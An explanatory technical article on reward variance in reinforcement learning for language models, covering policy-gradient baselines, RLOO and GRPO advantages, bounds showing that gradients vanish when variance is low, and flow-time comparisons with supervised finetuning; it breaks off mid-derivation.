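# Reward variance in reinforcement learning for language models

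## What is reward variance, and where does it enter training?

Reward variance measures how much rewards differ among the responses a language model is likely to give to one prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure assigns each one a number (the reward), and an optimiser changes the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Because this training relies on comparing responses, the model hardly changes when all its likely responses to a prompt earn almost the same reward, even if they are all bad.

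Developers apply reinforcement learning late in a model's training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. They use it to make a chatbot's answers more helpful or less harmful, and to make models better at mathematics and programming. The reward comes from different sources in these two uses, but the arithmetic is the same.

### One training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It generates a response by sampling one token at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a given prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the *policy* and written $\pi(y|x)$. Sampling from the policy twice on the same prompt usually gives two different responses.

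A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates one or more responses to each, and every response receives a reward $r(x,y)$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a *reward model*, a second neural network trained on human judgements about which of two responses is better. For a mathematics problem or a programming task, the reward can come from something simpler, a *verifier* program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. It typically returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

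The *expected reward* for a prompt is the average reward over all possible responses, with each response weighted by its probability:

$$V(x) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y).$$

With 0/1 rewards, a prompt's expected reward is the probability that a sampled response is correct, called the *pass rate* $p$. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, averaged over the training prompts.

To raise it, the optimiser needs the gradient of $V(x)$, the direction in which a small change of the model's parameters increases $V(x)$ fastest. Nobody can compute the sum above directly. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which is the size that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give for the Llama 3 model, there are more than $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. A small piece of calculus gets around this. The derivative of a logarithm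 gives $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting that into the sum turns it back into an average over responses:

$$\nabla V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y|x) \right].$$

The *policy gradient* is an average over responses, so a handful of sampled responses is enough for a rough estimate. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives it in full. The factor $\nabla \log \pi(y|x)$, the log-probability gradient, is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to go in that direction.

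Raw rewards are poor weights, though. Suppose that a reward model gives every sampled response something between 0.8 and 0.9. Each step then pushes up the probability of whatever the policy happened to produce, the weaker responses nearly as hard as the stronger ones, and the useful difference between them emerges only after averaging over many samples. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, a number that does not depend on the response under consideration. What remains, $r(x,y) - b$, is the *advantage* of the response: positive if the response did better than the baseline, negative if it did worse. The subtraction does not bias the gradient, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

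$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ b\, \nabla \log \pi(y|x) \right] = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y|x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A natural choice of baseline is the expected reward itself, which gives

$$\nabla V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \left( r(x,y) - V(x) \right) \nabla \log \pi(y|x) \right].$$

Reward variance enters training through the weights in this formula. Each weight is the deviation of a reward from the mean reward, and the variance is the average of the squared weights. If the variance is zero, every response the policy can produce has weight zero, so the gradient is zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that if the variance is small, the gradient is small too.

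### How the common methods choose a baseline

Most pipelines start with *supervised finetuning* (SFT), in which developers collect pairs of a prompt and a good response, then adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. SFT is not reinforcement learning and uses no reward, so reward variance does not arise at this stage.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the dominant method in early RLHF, trains an additional network, called the value model or critic, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. It uses this prediction as its baseline. PPO also clips its updates, so a token contributes no further gradient once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction. The critic requires substantial compute and memory, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) counts up to four models that PPO must hold in memory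 at once.

*REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO) does without the critic. It samples a *group* of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses as the baseline for each:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) leaves each response's own reward out of its baseline, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues on summarisation and dialogue, RLOO consistently beat PPO.

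*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced for mathematical reasoning, also samples a group and keeps PPO's clipping. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's reward standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}.$$

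Both RLOO and GRPO in its usual form assign one advantage to the entire response, and every token in it shares that value.

The numerators of the two formulas differ only by a constant factor. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for that constant. Apart from this constant, the advantages differ only in GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The effects of this division, good and bad, need a longer treatment.

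PPO, RLOO and GRPO can all include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy of itself. Lambert notes that many recent reasoning runs don't use it.

### The definition

For a policy $\pi$, a prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the reward variance as

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left( r(x,y) \right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \left( r(x,y) - V(x) \right)^2 \right].$$

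The square root of reward variance is the *reward standard deviation*, which has the same units as the reward. Reward variance depends on the policy, the prompt and the reward function, so it cannot be defined for a reward model alone. The variance also changes during training because the policy changes.

An equivalent form is easier to picture. Draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ independently from the policy and compare their rewards:

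$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left( r(x,y) \right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[ \left( r(x,y) - r(x,y') \right)^2 \right].$$

Expanding the square proves this. The two squared terms each average to $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ and, since the draws are independent, the cross term averages to $-2V(x)^2$, so the total is twice the variance. Reward variance is therefore half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses. Only responses with appreciable probability contribute much to it. For example, if a policy would solve a problem once in a billion attempts, the reward of 1 for that success adds about a billionth to the variance.

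With 0/1 rewards the formula becomes very short. Two independent responses disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, their squared gap is then 1, and half of the average is

$$p(1-p).$$

The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a pass rate of one half. It is symmetric around that point, so pass rates of 5% and 95% both give 0.0475. Low variance alone therefore doesn't show whether a prompt is hard or easy.

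Reward variance depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, while adding a constant does not change it. A verifier that awards 100 points for a correct answer instead of 1 would raise the variance by a factor of 10,000 without separating good responses from bad ones any better. The common switch from rewards of 0 and 1 to rewards of −1 and 1 quadruples it. Reward functions therefore have to be put on a common scale before their variances are compared, which is why Razin and colleagues normalise the reward models in their 2025 experiments.

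### Two quantities that share the name

In most of the reinforcement-learning literature, "variance" refers to noise in the gradient rather than variance in the reward. A training step computes its gradient from a few sampled responses, and a fresh sample from the same policy would give a somewhat different gradient. The spread of those estimates is the *gradient-estimate variance*. Baselines are used to reduce it, and PPO's critic partly serves the same purpose. Neither changes the current policy's reward variance, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged. Sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 8 also makes the gradient less noisy without changing the reward variance. Readers can safely assume that a "variance reduction" method targets the gradient estimate.

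Reward variance pooled across prompts can mislead because it includes differences between prompts. Suppose a batch has two problems with eight responses each, and the policy solves the easy problem all eight times and the hard one never. The sixteen rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for 0/1 rewards. Yet within each problem every response earned the same reward, so these rewards provide no basis for favouring one response over another to the same prompt. In general, when prompts have equally many responses, the pooled variance is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' average rewards. Only the within-prompt part reflects differences between responses to the same prompt.

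The distinction matters when monitoring a training run. TRL, an open-source training library, logs a metric called `reward_std`. According to the library's manual page, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, this metric covers the full batch, so it mixes the two parts. Someone watching it could conclude that a run has plenty of signal when it has very little. The better metric to watch is `frac_reward_zero_std`, the fraction of samples whose prompt shows no spread in reward.

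Mixing the two parts can also distort the advantages. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a search system in which a language model adds text to queries and documents to make them easier to match. Normalising rewards over the whole batch produced advantages that mostly reflected how hard a query was rather than how good the added text was.

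### A worked example

Suppose the policy gives eight responses to a mathematics problem and the verifier accepts two. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25, their variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, and their standard deviation is 0.433.

Under RLOO, one of the other seven responses is correct when the response being scored is correct, so its baseline is 1/7 and its advantage is $1 - 1/7 = 0.857$. For an incorrect response, two of the other seven are correct, so its baseline is 2/7 and its advantage is −0.286. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.25, from every reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.433, which gives 1.732 for each correct response and −0.577 for each incorrect one. Under both methods, the advantages sum to zero over the group, so the advantage of each of the two correct responses is three times as large in magnitude as that of each of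 the six incorrect ones.

The same calculation for other outcomes of the eight attempts gives:

| Correct responses | Mean reward | Variance | Standard deviation | RLOO advantage (correct / incorrect) | GRPO advantage (correct / incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.433 | 0.857 / −0.286 | 1.732 / −0.577 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.571 / −0.571 | 1 / −1 |
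| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Some GRPO implementations may give slightly different values because they divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation. Yamani's tutorial, *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, does this and gets a standard deviation of 0.53 for four correct responses out of eight. With this convention, the group with two correct responses has a standard deviation of 0.463, and its advantages shrink to 1.620 and −0.540.

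In the top and bottom rows all advantages are zero, because every response's score equals the baseline, which is 0 with eight failures and 1 with eight successes. RLOO's subtraction gives zero directly. GRPO's formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting the advantages to zero. The code in Yamani's tutorial gets the same result by adding $10^{-8}$ to the denominator.

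Such a *zero-variance group* does not prove that the policy's reward variance is zero, because the eight rewards are only a sample. A policy with a 5% pass rate has a reward variance of 0.0475, but all eight of its answers will still fail about two times out of three. Either way, the group contributes no reward-driven gradient at that training step, so it does not push the policy away from its eight wrong answers.

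## Why does the gradient vanish when likely responses earn the same reward?

A policy's probabilities over all possible responses to a prompt sum to 1, so training can make one response more likely only by making others less likely. If the likely responses all earn the same reward, moving probability among them does not change the expected reward. Only a shift towards a rare, better response would raise it, but a small parameter change moves very little probability onto a response that has almost none. The gradient measures how small parameter changes affect the expected reward, so it is close to zero.

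All of this applies to the exact gradient, which would result from averaging over an unlimited number of sampled responses, so sampling more responses would not make it larger.

### The policy gradient as a covariance

The log-probability gradient of a response, $g(y) = \nabla \log \pi(y|x)$, is a vector with one entry per model parameter. Its average over the policy's own responses is zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline from the reward does not bias the policy gradient.

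The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the second term vanishes, which leaves

$$\nabla V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)\, g(y)] = \text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\left( r(x,y),\, g(y) \right).$$

The formula applies to each parameter separately. A parameter's entry in the gradient is positive if the responses that become more likely when the parameter increases tend to earn above-average rewards. If all rewards are equal, their covariance with any quantity is zero, so the gradient is zero.

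A covariance is also a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Let $u$ be any direction of unit length in parameter space. The slope of the expected reward in that direction is

$$u \cdot \nabla V(x) = \rho_u \, \sigma \, s_u,$$

where $\sigma$ is the reward standard deviation, $s_u$ is the standard deviation of $u \cdot g(y)$, and $\rho_u$ is the correlation between the reward and $u \cdot g(y)$. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. A small $\sigma$ therefore makes the slope small in every direction, unless $s_u$ is very large.

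### The theorem and its proof

In their 2023 paper, Razin and colleagues turned this into a bound for language models. Their Theorem 1 holds for rewards between −1 and 1:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma^{2/3}.$$

- $\|\nabla V(x)\|$ is the length of the gradient vector for the prompt $x$.
- $L$ is the number of tokens in a response.
- $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits, the scores that the network computes for every token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of these scores with respect to the parameters, and its norm is the most it can stretch a vector. $\gamma$ is the largest such norm over all positions in the response and all possible preceding tokens.
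- $\sigma$ is the reward standard deviation for the prompt under the current policy.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the gradient's size that falls to zero as $\sigma$ does. It does not predict the size of any particular gradient, because nobody computes $\gamma$ for a large model.

The proof relies on the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The gradient of a single token's log-probability is the transposed Jacobian times a difference of two vectors: the vector with 1 in the sampled token's place and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of token probabilities. This difference has length at most 2, so each token contributes at most $2\gamma$ to $g(y)$, and a whole response at most $2L\gamma$. This limit holds however rare the response is, so its log-probability gradient cannot make up for its low probability.

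Razin and colleagues then split the responses by whether their reward is within a threshold $c$ of the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the responses with rewards more than $c$ from the mean have a total probability of at most $\sigma^2/c^2$. Their rewards can differ from the mean by at most 2, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma\sigma^2/c^2$ to the gradient. The remaining responses have rewards within $c$ of the mean and contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. Setting $c = \sigma^{2/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$, and their sum is the bound.

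### A shorter proof of a stronger bound

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares. Applied to the covariance, it gives

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le \mathbb{E}\left[\, |r(x,y) - V(x)| \, \|g(y)\| \,\right] \le \sigma \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|g(y)\|^2} \le 2L\gamma\sigma.$$

This bound is linear in the standard deviation. With rewards between −1 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most 1, so the linear bound is at least three times tighter than Theorem 1. At $\sigma = 0.01$ it is about 14 times tighter. The exponent 2/3 in Theorem 1 comes from how the proof splits the responses, not from any property of language models.

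The dependence on length can improve as well. Given the tokens so far, the log-probability gradient of the next token averages to zero. The contributions of different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, and their mean squares simply add. Each mean square is at most $\gamma^2$, so $\mathbb{E}\,\|g(y)\|^2 \le L\gamma^2$ and

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le \sqrt{L}\, \gamma\, \sigma.$$

For a response of 1,000 tokens, the factor in front of $\gamma\sigma$ drops from 2,000 to about 32.

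### The exact form for 0/1 rewards

When a verifier returns only 0 or 1, an exact formula replaces the bounds. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, compare the average log-probability gradient of correct responses, $g^+$, with that of incorrect responses, $g^-$. They call the difference $g^+ - g^-$ the *gradient gap* and show that

$$\nabla V(x) = p(1-p)\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

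Only correct responses have a nonzero reward, so $\nabla V(x) = \mathbb{E}[r\,g] = p\,g^+$. The average of $g$ over all responses is zero, so $p\,g^+ + (1-p)\,g^- = 0$. Solving the second equation for $g^-$ gives $g^+ - g^- = g^+/(1-p)$, and multiplying both sides by $p(1-p)$ gives $p(1-p)(g^+ - g^-) = p\,g^+ = \nabla V(x)$.

The first factor, $p(1-p)$, is the reward variance. The gradient gap is a vector whose direction separates correct from incorrect responses and whose length measures how strongly changes to the parameters can separate them. The gap is also the gradient of the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising the pass rate from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand increases the log-odds a lot, but it adds only 0.000009 to the expected reward.

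The simplest example is a softmax policy over two responses, one of them correct, with one logit each. Its gradient gap is $(1, -1)$ at every pass rate $p$, with length $\sqrt{2}$. The length of the gradient is $\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.35 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.014 at 1% and 0.00014 at 0.01%. Because the gap is constant, the entire decline comes from the reward variance, $p(1-p)$. The gradient's length is also 0.014 at 99%, but there the policy has almost nothing left to gain.

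### Why the three exponents do not conflict

The gradient now appears to scale with $\sigma^{2/3}$, with $\sigma$ and, since $p(1-p) = \sigma^2$, with $\sigma^2$. The first two are upper bounds, so both can hold even though one is lower. The table compares all three for 0/1 rewards, in units of $L\gamma$. The last column combines the exact formula with the upper bound of $4L\gamma$ on the length of the gradient gap.

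| Pass rate | $\sigma$ | Theorem 1: $6\sigma^{2/3}$ | Cauchy–Schwarz: $2\sigma$ | Gradient gap: $4p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 3.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.69 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.0995 | 1.29 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.1% | 0.0316 | 0.60 | 0.063 | 0.0040 |
| 0.01% | 0.0100 | 0.28 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |

It would be wrong to conclude that the gradient always shrinks with $\sigma^2$. Suppose the reward takes two values, $a$ for a fraction $p$ of the responses and $b$ for the rest, and let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the average log-probability gradients of the two kinds of response. Then

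$$\nabla V(x) = p(1-p)\,(a-b)\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;|a-b|.$$

If the two rewards move closer together while $p$ stays fixed, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation $\sigma$. If one kind of response becomes rare while the difference between the rewards stays fixed, the gradient shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^2$. For example, a reward model that gives 0.50 to half the responses and 0.52 to the other half produces a standard deviation of 0.01, and so does a verifier that accepts one response in 10,000. The gradient is 0.005 times the gap in the first case and 0.0001 times the gap in the second. So two prompts with the same reward standard deviation and equally long gradient gaps can have gradients that differ fiftyfold.

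The faster decline also occurs with three outcomes. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value $c$ in between for a safe fallback, such as admitting that the model does not know. They prove that if one of these outcomes has probability $p_o$, the gradient's length is at most $G(1-p_o)$, where $G$ is an upper limit on the length of the log-probability gradient. As any one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient therefore shrinks to zero at least as fast as the combined probability of the other two.

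### What the theorem does not need

None of these results depends on the average reward being low. The formula subtracts the mean, so a prompt on which every likely response earns 0.4 has as little gradient as one on which they all earn 0. Arora and colleagues saw the first case with a small maze-navigating network that earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0.4 for retreating to a safe square. Under both GRPO and RLOO, within a few gradient steps the network was retreating every time and had stopped solving mazes. Razin and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which the low-variance inputs started with a fairly high expected reward, and training still failed to maximise it.

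The gradient can vanish even when the policy is far from deterministic. A model can spread its probability over millions of differently worded wrong answers and still have a reward variance of almost zero. Earlier theory showed that the gradient of a softmax policy vanishes when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. This is a special case of low reward variance: if a single response has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reward variance is at most $4\varepsilon$. Razin and colleagues consider this case unlikely to matter for language models, which rarely produce such concentrated distributions over whole responses.

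More random sampling doesn't always fix this. A higher temperature flattens the token probabilities and makes the responses more diverse, but if the new responses are also wrong, their rewards are still equal.

### The extension to PPO

PPO follows the gradient of the expected reward only approximately. It samples responses from a fixed copy of the policy, $\bar\pi$, and makes several updates before it refreshes the copy. For each response, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\bar\pi(y|x)$. Clipping removes the response's gradient if the advantage is positive and the ratio rises above $1+\delta$, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio falls below $1-\delta$.

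Proposition 1 of Razin and colleagues limits the difference that this makes:

$$\|\nabla V_{\text{PPO}}(x) - \nabla V(x)\| \le \frac{12 L \gamma}{\delta}\, \text{TV}(\pi, \bar\pi).$$

Here $V_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's objective for the prompt, and $\text{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two policies give to each response. Combining the proposition with Theorem 1 yields

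$$\|\nabla V_{\text{PPO}}(x)\| \le 6L\gamma \left( \sigma^{2/3} + \frac{2}{\delta}\, \text{TV}(\pi, \bar\pi) \right).$$

A response is clipped only if its probability has changed by a large fraction, and the total variation distance limits the total probability of such responses to $3\,\text{TV}/\delta$. Each unit of that probability accounts for at most $4L\gamma$ of gradient, because an advantage is at most 2 and a log-probability gradient is at most $2L\gamma$. Multiplying the two limits gives the bound, $12L\gamma\,\text{TV}/\delta$.

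At the start of every PPO iteration, the two policies are identical, so the distance is zero and the two gradients are equal. The guarantee weakens quickly as the policies move apart later in the iteration. With $\delta = 0.2$, a total variation distance of only 0.01 adds 0.1 inside the brackets, about twice what a reward standard deviation of 0.01 adds. The distance usually stays small because PPO regularly refreshes its copy. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for the variant of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty. Both results treat a whole response as one action and use the exact expected reward as the baseline, while common implementations clip token by token and estimate the baseline with a critic.

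### Why Adam and a larger learning rate do not help

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the parameter's update by the square root of that average. Adam would therefore largely compensate for vanishing gradients if all the gradients in a training run shrank by the same factor, even a thousandfold.

But Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, which is an average over many prompts. Consider a batch of two prompts with equally long gradient gaps, one with a pass rate of 50% and the other with a pass rate of 0.1%. Their reward variances are 0.25 and about 0.001, so the first prompt contributes about 250 times as much gradient as the second. Adam divides each parameter's total gradient by a single number, which scales both contributions equally. The ratio stays the same, so the first prompt, which the policy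 already solves half the time, still determines almost all of the update.

Raising the learning rate fails for the same reason. A rate 250 times higher would give the harder prompt a normal step but make the easier prompt's step 250 times too large. When Razin and colleagues raised the learning rate by a factor of 10 to 1,000 on a question-answering dataset, the training reward fell.

The argument has exceptions. If every prompt in the batch had low variance, Adam would enlarge the whole gradient. It would also enlarge the updates of a parameter that affected only the responses to low-variance prompts, but nearly all parameters in a language model affect the responses to every prompt.

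More recent work suggests that Adam's rescaling does little in this kind of training. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, replacing AdamW, the common variant of Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every parameter. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per response, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.0% across six benchmarks with SGD and 69.5% with AdamW. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with SGD at that limit and better at 3,000 tokens.

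Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the quantity AdamW divides by varied 22 times less across parameters in reinforcement learning than in supervised finetuning. If it were the same for all parameters, AdamW would apply a single learning rate, which cannot change the balance between prompts. But the comparison uses absolute variation, which may be smaller partly because the reinforcement-learning gradients were smaller overall. The benchmark scores are therefore better evidence, although neither result isolates prompts with low reward variance.

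### Why the supervised gradient can survive

In supervised finetuning, the loss for a demonstrated response $y^*$ is $-\log \pi(y^*|x)$. A descent step moves the parameters along $g(y^*)$ with a weight of 1, whatever probability the policy gives to $y^*$. If a verifier accepts only $y^*$, the gradient of the expected reward points in the same direction, but its weight is $\pi(y^*|x)$. When that probability is one in a million, the supervised gradient is a million times larger than the expected-reward gradient.

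The gradient of a response's log-probability need not shrink as the response becomes rare. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a softmax over three outcomes. When the policy almost always chooses the fallback outcome, the gradient of the log-probability of success approaches a length of $\sqrt{2}$, however unlikely success is. In a full network, the Jacobian could still map this gradient to nearly zero, so the supervised gradient is typically strong but not guaranteed to be.

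The logarithm makes the difference. For 0/1 rewards,

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = (1-p)\,(g^+ - g^-),$$

which approaches the full gradient gap as the pass rate goes to zero. Arora and colleagues use this in their own training objective, a weighted sum of the log-probability of success and the log-probability of avoiding an error. They prove that its gradient does not vanish when the policy nearly always falls back or nearly always errs, provided that some change of the parameters could still move probability to a better outcome.

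The proof concerns the exact gradient. Estimating that gradient from the policy's own responses still requires sampling a successful response, whereas a demonstration provides one that the policy didn't have to generate.

### High variance without a gradient

The theorem guarantees a small gradient when reward variance is low, but it does not guarantee a large gradient when variance is high. The reward standard deviation $\sigma$ is only one of three factors in the slope $\rho_u\,\sigma\,s_u$, and the slope is zero in every direction if the reward is uncorrelated with the log-probability gradient, even when $\sigma$ is large.

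A policy with one trainable parameter $\theta$ shows how this can happen. It chooses among four responses, two long and two short. It adds $\theta$ to the logits of the long ones and subtracts $\theta$ from the logits of the short ones. At $\theta = 0$, all four are equally likely.

| Response | Reward | Log-probability gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1 | +1 |
| Long, incorrect | 0 | +1 |
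| Short, correct | 1 | −1 |
| Short, incorrect | 0 | −1 |

The pass rate is 50% and the reward variance is 0.25, the highest possible. The log-probability gradient averages zero over the correct responses and zero over the incorrect ones, so the gradient gap and the gradient are both zero. No value of $\theta$ would raise the pass rate, because $\theta$ controls only length and half the responses of either length are correct. A second parameter that raised the logits of both correct responses would have a gap of 1 and a gradient of 0.25, with the same rewards and variance.

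The gap can also be tiny without being zero. If $N$ equally likely responses each have their own logit and half are correct, the reward variance is again 0.25, but the gradient has length $1/(2\sqrt{N})$. That is 0.35 for two responses and 0.005 for 10,000. With separate logits, making one correct response more likely doesn't make the others more likely. Language models share parameters across responses, so they can learn something that many correct responses have in common. The length of the gap depends on how much those responses have in common.

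Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, a method for training models to use software tools, give a bound that includes this factor. For a single prompt it amounts to

$$\|\nabla V(x)\|^2 \le \lambda_{\max}\, R^2\, \sigma^2.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest value of $s_u^2$ in any direction, and $R^2$ is the share of the reward variance that a linear function of the log-probability gradient can explain. Lin and colleagues express $R^2$ through a normalised correlation. In the four-response example, $R^2$ is zero, and the bound correctly gives a zero gradient.

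In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) derive GRPO's gradient as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the gradient gap, with a square root because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. They note that the gap depends on the question and the model, so the pass rate $p$ alone does not determine the size of the gradient here either. Suk and Duan add that in real language models the gap itself may vanish during training, and their theory predicts that progress would then stall.

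## How long does training stay stuck in a flat region?

Training can be fast even if the gradient starts small, because the gradient can grow quickly. For example, when maximising $\theta^2$ from $\theta = 10^{-6}$, the gradient starts at only $2 \times 10^{-6}$ but grows in proportion to $\theta$. If $\theta$ moves at a speed equal to the gradient, it grows exponentially and reaches 1 in about 7 units of time. A proof that low reward variance makes training slow therefore has to show that the gradient stays small.

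The proofs below measure time under *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient ascent as the learning rate goes to zero. The parameters move continuously, with a velocity equal to the gradient:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \nabla \phi(\theta).$$

Here $\phi$ is the training objective, which is the expected reward averaged over the training prompts, minus any KL penalty. With a small learning rate $\alpha$, one step of ordinary gradient ascent covers about $\alpha$ units of time, so 100 units take about 10,000 steps at $\alpha = 0.01$.

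### A policy with one logit

Suppose a policy chooses between one correct and one incorrect response, and its only parameter $z$ is the log-odds of the correct one. The pass rate is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Under gradient flow on $p$, the parameter $z$ therefore rises at speed $p(1-p)$. The chain rule multiplies this by another $p(1-p)$ to convert movement in $z$ into movement in $p$:

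$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The time to get from a pass rate of $p_0$ to one half is

$$\int_{p_0}^{1/2} \frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

Supervised finetuning on the correct response maximises $\log p$ instead. Its gradient is $1-p$, so $dp/dt = p(1-p)^2$ and the time is

$$\int_{p_0}^{1/2} \frac{dp}{p(1-p)^2} = 2 - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

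| Initial pass rate | Initial reward variance | Time to 50%, maximising $p$ | Time to 50%, maximising $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

When the policy maximises the pass rate $p$, the term $1/p_0$ dominates the time needed to leave the flat region, so a tenfold drop in the initial pass rate $p_0$ makes that time about ten times longer. When the policy maximises $\log p$, the same drop adds only about 2.3 units of time.

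Training spends most of its time at very low pass rates. A policy that starts at 0.01% takes 10,017 units of time to reach 50%. About 9,000 of those are spent getting to 0.1%, and only 13 are spent going from 10% to 50%. At low pass rates $dp/dt$ is close to $p^2$, so doubling the pass rate takes about $1/(2p)$ units. The gradient grows during this time, but its relative growth rate is proportional to the pass rate. In the $\theta^2$ example, by contrast, every doubling takes the same time.

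Maximising $\log p$ instead of $p$ shortens training substantially only when $p$ is small. Going from 50% to 99% takes 108 units of time when maximising $p$ and 103 when maximising $\log p$, but by then much less reward is left to gain.

### The same separation in linear models

Razin and colleagues (2023) prove that this gap between reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning also exists for linear classifiers with any number of labels $K$. They assume $N$ orthonormal training inputs, meaning that each input has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, so training on one input does not change the predictions for another. The correct label earns a reward of 1 and every other label earns −1. The classifier starts out wrong on some input and gives all the incorrect labels for that input the same probability.

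Let $\mu$ be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of any incorrect one. It starts below zero, and the classifier gets the input right once $\mu$ reaches zero. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{2K e^{\mu}}{N(e^{\mu}+K-1)^2} \;\text{(reinforcement learning)}, \qquad \frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{K}{N(e^{\mu}+K-1)} \;\text{(supervised)}.$$

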